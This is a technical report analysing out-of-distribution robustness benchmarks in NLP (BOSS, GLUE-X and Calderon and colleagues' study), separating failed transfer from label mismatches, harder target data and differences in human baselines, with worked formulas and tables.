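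Potts and colleagues' results suggest that removing two- and four-star reviews from the training data affects scores. When training a later model, they too used only one-, three- and five-star reviews from Yelp and Amazon, but their test data still included two- and four-star reviews. The F1 score for positive Yelp reviews fell from 90.5 to 83.1, and for negative ones from 89.1 to 79.6. On Amazon, the two scores fell by 6 and 8 points. On SST, where they had kept the intermediate ratings in the training data, both scores changed by less than half a point. They also used fewer reviews than before and added DynaSent sentences, so the missing ratings may not be the only cause.

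A T5 model with about 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned on Amazon, scored 51.1% on DynaSent and 50.9% on SemEval, only slightly better than the smaller T5. This could be because both models had learned Amazon's rule well and the rule was wrong for these tests, or because the texts were just very hard. Two prompted OpenAI models, which Yuan and colleagues did not fine-tune on Amazon, did much better on both datasets. But two smaller prompted models did worse than T5 on SemEval, so avoiding Amazon's rule was not enough by itself to outscore T5 there.

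Different meanings of "neutral" plausibly caused a substantial part of the sentiment drops in BOSS. The published scores can't settle whether they did, because Yuan and colleagues give only one accuracy figure for each dataset. Separate results for each class would help. If the labels were mainly responsible, most of the mistakes should confuse "neutral" with one of the other classes, as they did when Potts and colleagues relabelled SST. Different definitions of "neutral" would not explain why a model often classified angry tweets as positive, if that is what happened.

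### Films, albums and courts

Named entity recognition has the most complicated label conversions in BOSS. Few-NERD, the training set, has eight broad types, including building, art, product and event. CoNLL has four: person, organisation, location and miscellaneous.

A disagreement over types is expensive, because the usual F1 score penalises it twice. Suppose a model finds all 100 names in a text but gives 20 of them a type that the official labels don't use. Each of the 20 counts as a wrong answer and as a missed name, so

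$$F_1=\frac{2\times 80}{2\times 80+20+20}=0.80$$

The model would lose 20 points without overlooking a single name.

Yuan and colleagues describe two ways of reconciling the datasets' entity types. When they compared candidate datasets, they relabeled Few-NERD's buildings, art, products and events as "miscellaneous" to match CoNLL. In their other experiments, they kept Few-NERD's eight types and left CoNLL's labels unchanged. Under the second method, a model that labeled the Olympic Games an event would lose points on CoNLL, which has no event type. The paper reports identical scores for both sets of experiments, so it is unclear which method produced them.

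Some individual decisions also look arbitrary. For CrossNER, they classed songs as art but albums as products. They rejected that dataset but kept E-NER, which has a similar problem. They used a four-type version in which legal entities count as miscellaneous. The model lost 32 points on E-NER, and some of that loss may come from names that Few-NERD's annotators would have placed under another type.

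The label conversions don't fully explain the failures here either. Yuan and colleagues made only a few sensible changes to the labels in WNUT, the social media dataset, such as treating corporations and groups as organisations. Yet the model lost 34 points on it, slightly more than on E-NER.

### Large drops without a change of rules

Many large drops remain when the test labels follow the same rules as the training labels, which is the main reason to doubt that mismatches caused most of the failures. Miller and colleagues collected new questions with SQuAD's own procedure, and models still lost an average of 17 points on questions about Amazon reviews. In the BOSS benchmark, the toxicity model lost more on AdvCivil than on any other dataset, even though AdvCivil's comments were altered versions of comments from the training source and kept their original labels.

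HANS is also a poor example of a failure caused by labels. Gupta and colleagues trained T5-11B on WANLI, which has the same three labels as MNLI, and it did not break down on any part of HANS. They had to merge the labels in the same way as for an MNLI model. Since changing the training data was enough to help, the merged labels were probably not what defeated the MNLI models. (The WANLI model's accuracy on its own test data was only 78.3%, so it had less to lose.)

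Some datasets with different labels caused hardly any drop. OLID's annotators labeled tweets as offensive rather than toxic, and the Civil Comments model lost only 2.2 points on it. Perhaps the two definitions agree on most tweets. But a small drop is weaker evidence of robustness when the conversion makes the test easier. A sentiment dataset with no neutral class removes the class on which Potts and colleagues' model did worst, which could hide a loss on the other two.

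Defenders of these tests can also reply that systems in real use often encounter new labeling conventions. A hotel chain might buy a sentiment model to find guests with mixed feelings. If the model gives those guests the same label as guests who only asked about parking, it fails to do what the hotel needs, even if "neutral" meant three stars on Amazon.

That reply is right about usefulness, but the drop still doesn't measure failed transfer. Mismatched labels and failed transfer have different solutions. If the hotel chain's labeling rule differs from Amazon's, the chain can relabel some training examples or choose a better dataset. New label definitions won't help much if the model can't understand hotel reviews.

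### The experiment that would settle it

To separate the two problems, researchers would have to ask annotators to apply the training source's rule to the shifted texts, and then score the model again with the new labels. Call the model's accuracy on its own source $A$, its accuracy on the shifted texts with their original labels $B$, and its accuracy on the same texts with the new labels $B'$. Then

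$$A-B=(A-B')+(B'-B)$$

The labels account for $B'-B$ of the source drop. The rest, $A-B'$, comes from the texts and may reflect failed transfer or greater difficulty.

For the shift from Amazon to SemEval, $A$ is 90.9 and $B$ is 49.9. If the model scored 75 with the new labels, 25 of the 41 points would come from the change in labeling rule. If it scored 52, only 2 points would come from that change, and the hypothesis about "neutral" would be mostly wrong. About 1,000 tweets would be enough to distinguish these outcomes, since the standard error of a score near 50% would be 1.6 points.

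Amazon is an awkward source for this experiment because customers chose the stars themselves, without written instructions, and knew things about the product that they may not have mentioned. Annotators would have to guess how many stars the person who wrote a tweet would have given. They should therefore also guess the stars for a sample of Amazon reviews, with the real ones hidden. If they recovered only 80% of the original Amazon labels, disagreements on the tweets would be hard to interpret.

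The annotators should also be able to mark tweets that the rule doesn't fit. Many tweets don't evaluate anything, so it makes little sense to give them a star rating. If a third of SemEval were like this, that would be an important finding about the split, and forcing labels onto those tweets would hide it.

For GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues gave annotators instructions and a few examples from each training source, then had them label 1,000 examples from each of the 15 shifted datasets. They used the answers to measure human performance against the original labels. Rescoring the models with those answers as the correct labels would give a first estimate of $B'-B$ for each dataset without any new annotation.

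## Telling harder data apart from failed transfer

Relabelling a shifted dataset would remove the effect of a changed labelling rule, but some of the remaining drop could come from harder texts. Calderon and colleagues give a hypothetical example. A model trained on texts from domain A scores 90 on A and 75 on two other domains, B and C. Its source drop is 15 points on both, so it seems to handle them equally badly. But a model trained on B scores 80 on B, while a model trained on C scores only 70 on C. The model trained on A is 5 points worse than the first on B but 5 points better than the second on C, so its low score on C is hard to blame on failed transfer.

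### A second reference point

Let $s(A,B)$ be the score of a model trained on A and tested on B. The source drop compares $s(A,B)$ with the model's score at home, $s(A,A)$. The target drop compares it with the score of a model trained on the target, $s(B,B)$. Adding and subtracting $s(B,B)$ links the two:

$$\underbrace{s(A,A)-s(A,B)}_{\text{source drop}}=\underbrace{s(B,B)-s(A,B)}_{\text{target drop}}+\underbrace{s(A,A)-s(B,B)}_{\text{in-domain difference}}$$

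In the thought experiment, the 15 points split into 5 + 10 for B and −5 + 20 for C. The in-domain difference measures how much harder the target is for a model trained on data from it.

*WILDS* (2020), a benchmark of shifts from real applications, had already described keeping the test set fixed and changing the training data, which it calls a "test-to-test" comparison. It did not use this comparison for any of its datasets, because training a model on the target takes a lot of labelled target data. Where feasible, it instead trained on a mixture of source and target data, which takes less target data.

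Both drops have practical uses. A company that bought a classifier advertised as 90% accurate and gets 75% on its own texts has lost 15 points, whatever the reason. The target drop helps it decide whether to label texts from the new source and train on them, which would raise accuracy by about 5 points for B but lower it for C.

The signs of the two drops give four possible outcomes.

| Source drop | Target drop | Interpretation |
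|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | The model does worse than at home, and a model trained on the target would do better |
| Positive | Negative | The model does worse than at home, but training on the target would not help |
| Negative | Positive | The target is easier, which hides the fact that a model trained on it would do better still |
| Negative | Negative | The model does better than at home and better than a model trained on the target |

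The third outcome is the easiest to miss because a researcher who calculates only the source drop sees an improvement. The fourth can happen when the target is easy but has fewer training examples or noisier labels than the source.

### Earlier results with both drops

Several of the early studies published enough scores to calculate both drops. The question-answering results below are exact-match scores from Talmor and Berant's BERT models. The inference scores come from Arora, Huang and He's RoBERTa models, and the film-review scores come from Hendrycks and colleagues' BERT models.

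| Trained on | Tested on | Source drop | Target drop | In-domain difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | NewsQA | 46.2 | 14.2 | 32.0 |
| NewsQA | SQuAD | −14.4 | 17.6 | −32.0 |
| SNLI | RTE | 22.6 | 7.6 | 15.0 |
| RTE | SNLI | −6.9 | 8.1 | −15.0 |
| SST-2 | IMDb | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.1 |
| IMDb | SST-2 | 4.2 | 4.3 | −0.1 |

Reversing the direction of transfer between SQuAD and NewsQA changes the source drop by about 60 points but the target drop by only 3. From SQuAD to NewsQA, about two thirds of the source drop is in-domain difference, so a researcher who attributed all of it to failed transfer would have understated the model's robustness. In the other direction, a researcher who relied on the source drop would have concluded that nothing was lost, although a model trained on SQuAD would have scored 17.6 points higher on SQuAD. The source drop can therefore understate or overstate robustness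 on the same two datasets, depending on which one the model was trained on.

The film-review datasets were about equally hard for BERT, so the source drop was a good measure of failed transfer between them. Other large failures remain when the comparison is with a model trained on the target dataset. On WikiHop, for example, the model trained on HotpotQA scored 42.7 points below the one trained on WikiHop.

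The RTE figures are less reliable because RTE may have too few training examples. With more, the RTE model might reach 80 instead of 75.1, which would raise the SNLI-to-RTE target drop from 7.6 points to 12.5.

### Small average drops in most of the tasks

Calderon and colleagues first posted their study in 2023 and published it in November 2024. They assembled a benchmark of seven tasks, each with several domains, and measured over 14,000 shifts across 21 models. Some were fine-tuned, and others were large language models prompted with a few examples.

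When every domain serves as both source and target for every other, the average source drop equals the average target drop. The in-domain difference from A to B is the negative of the one from B to A, so the differences cancel:

$$\big[s(A,A)-s(B,B)\big]+\big[s(B,B)-s(A,A)\big]=0$$

The table above has the same property. Between SQuAD and NewsQA, for example, both drops average 15.9 points. A single average per task can therefore summarise both measures, and differences in difficulty between the domains don't affect it. BOSS can't average out these differences because it has one training set per task and never tests transfer in the opposite direction.

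For the large fine-tuned models, the average drop was 2 to 3 points in sentiment analysis, about 1.5 in natural language inference and under 0.5 in question answering. It was much larger, at 22 to 24 points, in aspect-based sentiment analysis, which deals with opinions about particular features, such as a laptop's battery or a restaurant's service.

Averages this small can include much larger drops on individual shifts. Suppose a model loses 12 points going from an easy domain to a hard one and gains 9 going the other way. The average drop is only 1.5 points, but a company moving from the easy domain to the hard one would still see a 12-point drop.

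### What the correlation with difficulty can explain

Calderon and colleagues checked how closely the source drop followed the in-domain difference. A straight-line relationship between the two accounted for 83% of the variation in the source drop for inference (R² = 0.83) and 75% for question answering (R² = 0.75). They concluded that a large source drop often comes from moving to a harder domain.

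That is a reasonable conclusion about why some source drops in their benchmark were larger than others. But the in-domain difference is itself one of the two parts of the source drop, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. If the two parts vary independently, then

$$R^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{in-domain difference})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{in-domain difference})+\mathrm{Var}(\text{target drop})}$$

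Suppose the in-domain differences have a standard deviation of 4 points. If the target drops have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, R² is 0.83. If the target drops instead have a standard deviation of 10 points, R² falls to 0.14, even though the domains differ in difficulty as much as before. A benchmark in which transfer rarely fails badly will tend to have a high R² for this reason alone.

R² also doesn't measure the average amount of failed transfer. If every shift in the inference task had lowered the model's score by another 20 points, all the source drops would have risen equally and R² would still have been 0.83. The small average drops are therefore better evidence of robustness than the correlation.

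### Prompted models and differences in vocabulary

The prompted models also lost accuracy under shift, but less than the fine-tuned ones. Fine-tuned models did best when the training and test texts came from the same domain, while prompted models often did better across domains.

A small drop alone would not be strong evidence that prompted models are robust. A handful of examples in a prompt changes a model much less than thousands of training examples do, so replacing the prompt examples with ones from another domain should matter less too. A model that ignored the examples would have no drop. The higher cross-domain scores are more convincing, because a model can't get those by ignoring the task. But the study was finished by 2024, so it doesn't cover the much stronger models released since.

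Calderon and colleagues also found that the size of the drop correlated with how much word frequencies differed between the domains. Reviews of kitchen equipment and reviews of novels, for example, share few frequent nouns, so their word frequencies differ more than those in reviews of two kinds of novel. This somewhat supports the view that distance matters, although SimCSE similarity predicted losses poorly in BOSS. The two results are compatible, since distance should predict losses better when the collection method and the labels stay the same.

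A distance measure that is the same in both directions can at best predict the average of the two drops. Word frequencies also miss changes in sentence structure and meaning. *Characterizing and Measuring Linguistic Dataset Drift* (Chang, Halder and colleagues, 2023) measured changes in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning separately, for sentiment analysis and inference. Combined, the three measures predicted which individual examples a model would get right better than the other measures that don't depend on a particular model. Distances based on the fine-tuned model's own embeddings predicted this much better still.

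### Whether challenge sets exaggerate the problem

Calderon and colleagues argue that earlier research overstated the problem by relying too heavily on challenge sets and the source drop. Their results support this for shifts like the ones they tested. A model that scores at chance on a test designed to defeat it may lose only a point or two on a new genre.

Most of their domains, though, are slices of a single dataset, like the genres of MNLI that Hendrycks and colleagues compared. Slices of a dataset all follow the same labelling rules, so mismatched labels aren't a problem. They also share a collection procedure and often similar annotators, which keeps the shifts mild. Yuan and colleagues would probably have left many of these shifts out of BOSS.

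Miller and colleagues' experiment suggests how much this matters. They kept the question-writing procedure fixed but took passages from entirely different sources, and the average SQuAD model lost 14 points or more on Reddit and Amazon. The drop in Calderon and colleagues' question-answering task was under 0.5 points. Miller and colleagues collected the new questions only for testing, so the target drops are unknown. But people scored high on these questions, so ambiguous or unanswerable questions can't explain the whole loss.

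HANS is a more direct test of the claim about challenge sets. BERT's source drop from MNLI to HANS was about 29 points. After training on similar template sentences, BERT scored nearly 100% on HANS. Using that as the target-trained score gives a target drop of about 45 points, much larger than the source drop. HANS was easy for a model with suitable training, so difficulty can't explain BERT's failure on it. The target drop probably exaggerates the failure, because part of the improvement came from learning the templates.

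A challenge set can have a large source drop because its examples are hard for any model or because the original training taught the model a bad rule. We can tell these explanations apart only by comparing the model with one trained on the target data, or by some equivalent comparison. Calderon and colleagues' benchmark consists of natural shifts, so it can't show which explanation is more common among challenge sets.

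### The task with the largest drop

Aspect-based sentiment analysis is the only task discussed here whose domains come from separately annotated datasets, and its average drop is about ten times that of ordinary sentiment analysis. Differences in difficulty between domains cancel out in the average, so they can't explain it. The model may have failed to transfer, or annotators of different datasets may have followed different rules.

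Both explanations are plausible. A model trained on laptop reviews has learned that people comment on batteries and screens, which does little to help it recognise "risotto" as a feature of a restaurant. But annotators could also easily disagree about whether the feature in "the staff at the front desk" is the whole phrase or just "staff", and a model trained on one convention would lose points under the other.

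The target drop can't separate these explanations because it includes points lost to mismatched labels. A target-trained model learns the target's labelling rule, so it scores higher than a transferred model that follows a different rule. In the earlier example of three 15-point drops on film and restaurant reviews, the target drop would be zero only for the terse, ironic reviews. It would be about 15 points both for the unfamiliar restaurant reviews and for the lukewarm film reviews that new annotators had labelled differently.

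If annotators relabeled the other datasets using one dataset's labeling rule, the results would show how much of the 22 to 24 point drop comes from differences in labeling. Without that check, this drop, the largest in the study, is weak evidence about robustness.

### When the target-trained model is a poor yardstick

The target drop depends on a second model, which may have learned a shortcut. Suppose a dataset's annotators tended to use the word "nobody" in hypotheses that contradict the premise. A model trained on that dataset can score highly by relying on that word. A model trained on other data hasn't learned this shortcut, so it scores lower and has a positive target drop, even if it understands the sentences better. The target drop then makes the transferred model look less robust than it is.

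A shortcut that works in both datasets hides a failure. Suppose two slices of MNLI both contain many pairs in which shared words signal entailment. Models trained on either slice can use the word-matching shortcut on the other, so both drops will be close to zero, but the models would still fail on pairs like those in HANS. Slices of one dataset are especially likely to share shortcuts because the same procedure produced them all. This seriously limits what Calderon and colleagues' low averages can show about robustness, at least for natural language inference.

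The target drop is also small if both models are bad at the task. If a transferred model and a target-trained model both score 55% on contracts, the target drop is zero, but neither model is reliable enough to read a contract. The target drop shows only that more training data of the same kind may not help much.

Training on the target dataset sometimes goes wrong, as it probably did for T5-Large on NewsQA in Gupta and colleagues' study. Using that model's score as the reference would make almost any model transferred to NewsQA look robust. Researchers can guard against this by training several models on the target dataset and checking that their scores are plausible.

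### Separating changed inputs from changed labels

A different approach is to divide the drop by what changed in the data. Cai and colleagues' method, whose three-part formula appeared in the first section, needs labelled examples from both sources but no model trained on the target. It changes the mix of inputs, then the labels, then the inputs again. In between, it uses the shared distribution S, which Cai and colleagues define as

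$$s(x)\propto\frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

where $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the frequencies of input $x$ in the training and target data. To estimate it, they train a second classifier to guess which dataset an input came from. They then give more weight to training examples that look as if they came from the target, and to target examples that look as if they came from the training data.

Suppose there are only two kinds of review, long and short.

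| Review | Share of training data | Share of target data | Error with training labels | Error with target labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | 20% | 5% | 5% |
| Short | 20% | 80% | 25% | 35% |

The model's error is 9% on the training source and 29% on the target. The formula gives long and short reviews equal weight in S, so the error rises from 9% to 15%, then to 20%, then to 29%. The second step, 5 points, comes from the labels. The other two steps, 15 points in total, come from the larger share of short reviews.

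Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, use a simpler division that changes all the inputs first and the labels second. With $R_P$ and $R_Q$ again standing for the errors under the training and target labels, it is

$$E_Q[R_Q]-E_P[R_P]=\big(E_Q[R_P]-E_P[R_P]\big)+E_Q[R_Q-R_P]$$

In the example, this assigns 12 points to the inputs and 8 to the labels. Changing the labels first would assign them only 2 points, because short reviews are rare in the training data. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2022) handles this dependence with Shapley values, which average a cause's contribution over every possible order. Here that gives 15 points for inputs and 5 for labels, which happens to match the result of Cai and colleagues' method.

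The label part could come from a changed rule or from careless annotation of the short target reviews, either of which could raise the error from 25% to 35%. A model trained on target data would help distinguish the two, since it could learn a new rule but not random mistakes.

### Testing the method where the cause was known

Cai and colleagues checked their method on census data with shifts they created. They moved an employment model from West Virginia to Maryland and left out education, which differs between the states and affects employment. The method attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a changed relationship between inputs and labels, and 0.8 and 1.4 points to the two input steps. Adding education to the model raised its accuracy in Maryland from 61% to 70%.

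They also trained a model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on the general population. The method attributed 17.2 points of the accuracy drop to inputs that were rare or absent in training, and almost nothing to the other two steps. Training on data from all ages raised accuracy from 66% to 73%.

The distinction between the two input steps was less useful when young people were merely overrepresented. The method correctly identified the inputs as the problem, attributing 2.0 points to familiar but harder inputs and 5.2 to new or rare ones. The larger figure for new or rare inputs might suggest collecting more data, but reweighting the existing data was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

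### Why text makes the division harder

Few people have applied these methods to text. In one example, Singh and colleagues studied a model that detects toxic comments. Its accuracy was only 1.3 points lower on comments that mention women than on the rest of the dataset. They then tested whether accuracy had dropped by more than 5 points for any group making up at least 5% of the comments. They found strong evidence of such a drop from changed inputs (a p-value of 0.00) but none from changed labels (0.83). The affected comments tended to discuss politics, society, race and identity more.

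This result is expected because both groups of comments come from one dataset with one labelling procedure. It shows that the method can find a concentrated loss even when the average loss is small, but not whether it works on datasets with conflicting labelling rules.

Two datasets rarely contain the same sentence, so researchers have to compare embeddings or other summaries, and the result depends on what the summary preserves. Cai and colleagues found this when they applied their method to two classifiers using the same satellite images and labels. For an ordinary classifier, the method attributed 7.4 points to changed inputs and almost none to labels. For a second classifier, whose learned features made old and new images hard to tell apart, it attributed 5.3 points to labels and only 1.7 to inputs.

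The same problem occurs with text. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, tested GPT-4.1 on competition mathematics problems and on altered versions of them. Some alterations changed only surface details such as the numbers, while others changed the reasoning needed. Lin and colleagues estimated performance on the altered problems by adjusting for the differences visible in a representation of the text. The estimates were too optimistic for both kinds of alteration, and more so when the reasoning had changed.

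Most of the simpler representations, including BERT's, barely distinguished the original problems from those that needed new reasoning. With such a representation, Cai and colleagues' method would treat the two sets as nearly identical inputs and attribute most of the drop to changed labels, even though the rules of mathematics were the same. A researcher comparing sentiment datasets could make the same mistake if the embeddings did not capture irony.

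Lin and colleagues allow for missing information by calculating a worst case, which depends on an assumption about how much could be missing. When they trained models against this worst case, moderate assumptions improved performance on the new data, while overly pessimistic ones reduced it. For hate speech on Reddit and Gab, models did best with almost no adjustment for missing information. The two sites' users may already have been similar, since the Reddit comments came from communities chosen for their resemblance to Gab's.

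Whether a shift is in the inputs or the labels depends on what counts as input. Hupkes and colleagues point out that adding the name of the domain to each text can turn a label shift into an input shift. A model can then learn "three stars, by Amazon's rule" and "no sentiment, by DynaSent's rule" as separate tasks. But the two datasets would no longer have any inputs in common, so Cai and colleagues' method would not work. The method also can't be applied directly to F1, the usual score for question answering and named entity recognition.

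For an existing pair of text datasets, the target drop is therefore the more practical check for difficulty, if there is enough labelled data to train a good model on the target. Relabelling a sample is a more direct check for changed labelling rules than inferring them from embeddings. A researcher who did both for SQuAD and NewsQA could find out how much of the 14-point target drop comes from CNN's articles and how much from conventions about where an answer should end.

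## How people score on the same shifts in GLUE-X

For every task in GLUE-X, Yang and colleagues compared models' drop in score under shift with how people do on the same texts. If people who learn a task from one dataset also lose points on another, the second dataset may be harder or follow different rules.

### Eight tasks and their shifted test sets

Yang and colleagues used eight of GLUE's nine tasks, leaving out WNLI, a very small set of pronoun puzzles. A preprint of their paper has 13 shifted test sets, and the version published in 2023 has 15.

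| Training set | What the model decides | Shifted test sets include |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | Whether a film-review sentence is positive | IMDb, Yelp, Amazon, Flipkart (all reviews) |
| MNLI | Entailment, neutral or contradiction | MNLI-mismatched, SNLI, SICK |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence answers a question | NewsQA |
| RTE | Whether one text entails another | SciTail (science questions), HANS |
| MRPC | Whether two news sentences mean the same | QQP |
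| QQP | Whether two questions are duplicates | MRPC |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are | SICK |
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is acceptable English | Grammar Test |

Many of these dataset pairs were already familiar. Yuan and colleagues later listed GLUE-X among the works that chose datasets by rule of thumb or popularity, and noted that it used SST and IMDb, the pair they considered too similar.

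The fine-tuned models lost an average of 20.05% of their in-distribution score, and ELECTRA-large, the best of them, lost 16.33%. People's average score fell from 87.10 to 80.14. GLUE-X reports this as a 7.82% drop, but the two averages give 7.99%. Either way, people lost about half as large a share of their score as ELECTRA-large did.

### Two groups of annotators

For the shifted test sets, a crowdsourcing company recruited annotators who had either an undergraduate degree in English or a PhD from an English-speaking country. Yang and colleagues gave them guidance only from the training dataset, to put them in roughly the same position as the models. The annotators then labelled 1,000 examples from each shifted test set. For instance, someone who had learned from MNLI what "contradiction" means had to apply that meaning to SICK. Two people labelled each example, except in SICK, where ten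 did.

The human ID score almost certainly comes from a different group of people, because it matches the average that Nangia and Bowman (2019) reported in *Human vs. Muppet* for human performance on GLUE itself. They hired non-expert crowdworkers, trained them on 20 examples per task and had them label up to 500 test examples. Five workers labelled each example, and for most tasks the majority vote counted as the human answer.

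A majority vote can raise the score considerably. If five people are each right 85% of the time and make their mistakes independently, their majority is right

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}(0.85)^k(0.15)^{5-k}\approx 97\%$$

of the time. Real annotators often stumble on the same examples, so the gain is smaller in practice. Two annotators can't outvote a mistake at all. Some of the human loss in GLUE-X could therefore come from the smaller number of votes, though the better-educated annotators may have made up for this. Miller and colleagues avoided the problem in their SQuAD experiment by testing the same people on every dataset.

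The two human averages also cover different tasks. The GLUE average of 87.1 includes WNLI, on which people scored 95.9, but GLUE-X has no WNLI. Without WNLI, the human average on GLUE is about 85.9, and the human drop from GLUE to GLUE-X shrinks from 7.0 points to 5.8.

### Losses task by task

The table below, calculated for this report, combines Nangia and Bowman's scores with those of Yang and colleagues. Most scores are accuracy percentages. MRPC and QQP use the average of accuracy and F1, while STS-B and CoLA use correlations multiplied by 100.

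| Task | People, ID | People, OOD | Loss | ELECTRA-large, ID | ELECTRA-large, OOD | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 97.8 | 92.4 | 5.4 | 97.3 | 94.7 | 2.6 |
| MNLI | 92.0 | 84.1 | 7.9 | 89.3 | 76.9 | 12.4 |
| QNLI | 91.2 | 81.1 | 10.1 | 93.7 | 80.4 | 13.2 |
| RTE | 93.6 | 86.5 | 7.1 | 88.5 | 78.7 | 9.7 |
| MRPC | 83.6 | 79.3 | 4.2 | 92.6 | 70.0 | 22.6 |
| QQP | 70.0 | 78.5 | −8.5 | 89.8 | 77.2 | 12.6 |
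| STS-B | 92.7 | 80.3 | 12.4 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 6.9 |
| CoLA | 66.4 | 59.0 | 7.4 | 74.3 | 37.9 | 36.5 |
| Average | 85.9 | 80.1 | 5.8 | 89.2 | 74.6 | 14.6 |

These results give some support to Yang and colleagues' claim that testing on only one or a few tasks inflated earlier accuracy figures. ELECTRA-large's loss was below its average on six of the eight tasks, because MRPC and especially CoLA raise that average. A researcher who picked one task at random would usually have reported a smaller loss than GLUE-X does, but one who picked CoLA would have reported a loss two and a half times as large.

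The human gain on QQP is probably not real. Nangia and Bowman measured human scores on GLUE's test sets, while Yang and colleagues measured the models' ID scores on its validation sets. This makes little difference for most tasks, but on QQP, BERT-large averages about 81 on the test set and 90 on the validation set. If people would also have scored nine points higher on the validation set, their gain would become a loss of about half a point, and their average loss over the eight tasks would rise to 6.9 points.

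### What the human loss can contain

Subtracting the human loss from a model's loss does not reliably isolate failed transfer. For ELECTRA-large, the subtraction would leave about 9 points (14.6 minus 5.8). But people lost more than the model on SST-2 and STS-B, so the same calculation would give negative amounts of failed transfer on those tasks.

The drop in human scores is a more reliable guide to the effect of random label errors than to that of mismatched labels or difficult examples. If the shifted dataset has more random label errors than the training source, people and models lose roughly the same number of points, provided they are about equally accurate.

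Mismatched labels can lower a model's score more than a person's, because the model has learned the source's labelling rule more thoroughly. Suppose 10% of the shifted examples have labels that contradict that rule. A model that follows the rule perfectly gets all of them wrong and loses 10 points. An annotator who has seen only a few examples relies more on common sense. If common sense agrees with the new labels on half of the mismatched examples, the annotator loses only 5 points, so the human drop reflects only half of the mismatch.

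Nangia and Bowman found signs of this difference in how well people and models learn a dataset's rules. On QQP's own test set, BERT-large scored 89.3% accuracy and 72.1 F1, while people scored 80.4% and 59.5. Nangia and Bowman had struggled to write short instructions that matched QQP's labels. When they trained BERT on only 500 examples, its scores fell to 75.4% and 51.2, below people's. Much of BERT's advantage evidently came from its 364,000 training examples, from which it could learn distinctions that the instructions missed. A model can lose this advantage over the annotators when it is tested on another dataset.

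Examples can also be harder for people but not for models, or the reverse. HANS, one of the shifted sets for RTE, was hard for both crowdworkers and BERT, but for different reasons. Difficult sentences might lower people's scores by a few points and a model's by far more, and the drop in human scores isn't enough to tell how much of that difference comes from the model failing to transfer what it learned.

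The human loss can also be too large, because people misread instructions and lose concentration, especially when they have to label a thousand long reviews. Those mistakes aren't evidence about the data's labels. The human loss therefore doesn't set a minimum or maximum for how much of a model's loss comes from causes other than failed transfer. That amount is probably more than zero, though, since people lost points on at least seven of the eight tasks after allowing for the different test sets.

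Yang and colleagues also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5 under conditions closer to the annotators', giving it one training-source example per label in the prompt and testing it on 1,000 examples for each task. Its average score fell from 78.39 to 66.90, a loss of 11.5 points, or 14.7%. So the models' larger losses can't be due only to their thousands of training examples. Yang and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's pretraining data may have included some of the test sets, which weakens this comparison.

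### Why models beat people on sentiment

ELECTRA-large scored 94.67 on the shifted sentiment sets and people scored 92.36. The people labelled at least 3,000 reviews, so the standard error of their score is at most about 0.5 points and sampling is unlikely to explain the gap. On QNLI, where T5-large scored 81.72 and people scored 81.10, the difference is much less certain. The annotators labelled only 1,000 NewsQA examples, so the standard error of their score is 1.2 points.

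This result doesn't show that the model understands reviews better than people do. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined the human scores on popular language tests and found that many weren't reliable enough to support such claims. On SuperGLUE, people answered as little as 3% of a test set, while the systems answered all of it. Some tasks scored people by majority vote, and another averaged their individual scores. Pay, where known, ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some official labels were wrong or ambiguous.

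Declerck and colleagues also point out that a system can give the expected answer without good evidence by finding accidental patterns that link the training and test examples. People can't do this with a handful of examples. The system's advantage should be smaller when the test dataset comes from another source, but it may not disappear if both datasets contain reviews.

The sentiment shifts in GLUE-X seem mild for a good model. ELECTRA-large lost only 2.6 points, and its remaining errors may include reviews whose labels people would dispute. The small drop fits Yuan and colleagues' complaint about SST and IMDb, though the average doesn't show how much each review site contributed.

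### How Grammar Test affects the average

CoLA has by far the largest gap between people and ELECTRA-large. Its sentences come from linguistics publications, where authors mark examples as acceptable or unacceptable. Yang and colleagues made the shifted set, Grammar Test, from multiple-choice fill-in-the-blank questions in public high-school English exams. They filled the blank with the correct option to make an acceptable example and with a wrong option to make an unacceptable one. English teachers who were native speakers or had a degree in teaching English supplied the correct answers. The full set has 304,277 examples.

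One Grammar Test item, "Is there a post office near here? Yes, there isn't.", is labelled "unacceptable" because the answer contradicts itself. Exam questions can also have options that are grammatical but don't fit the meaning. A student who completes "It was raining, ___ I took my umbrella" with "but" instead of "so" would probably lose the mark, yet a model trained on CoLA could reasonably accept the sentence because it is good English. Some of the drop in performance on Grammar Test may therefore come from a difference between the two datasets in what counts as unacceptable.

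People's scores don't show how much of the drop from CoLA to Grammar Test comes from a mismatch between the two datasets' rules for judging sentences. People scored 7.4 points lower on Grammar Test, but CoLA was already hard for them. In an earlier study that Nangia and Bowman cite, a majority vote of five linguistics PhD students scored only 71.3 on CoLA. ELECTRA-large lost 36.5 points, about five times as much as people did. A mismatch could explain some of that difference if the model had learned CoLA's rule more closely than people had, but it is also likely that the model failed to apply what it had learned to the new test.

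The size of the gap depends partly on the scoring. CoLA uses the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 100 for perfect answers and about 0 for guessing. If the two labels are equally common and the mistakes are evenly divided between them, a model with accuracy $a$ has a coefficient of

$$\mathrm{MCC}=100\,(2a-1)$$

Under those conditions, the human score of 58.98 corresponds to an accuracy of about 79.5%, and ELECTRA-large's 37.85 to about 68.9%. The gap shrinks from 21.1 points to 10.6 points of accuracy, so CoLA counts for roughly twice as much in the GLUE-X average as it would if every task used accuracy.

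Leaving CoLA out changes the comparison noticeably. Yang and colleagues don't report this figure, but their task scores are enough to calculate it:

| Average OOD score | People | ELECTRA-large | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eight tasks | 80.14 | 74.62 | 5.5 |
| Without CoLA | 83.17 | 79.88 | 3.3 |

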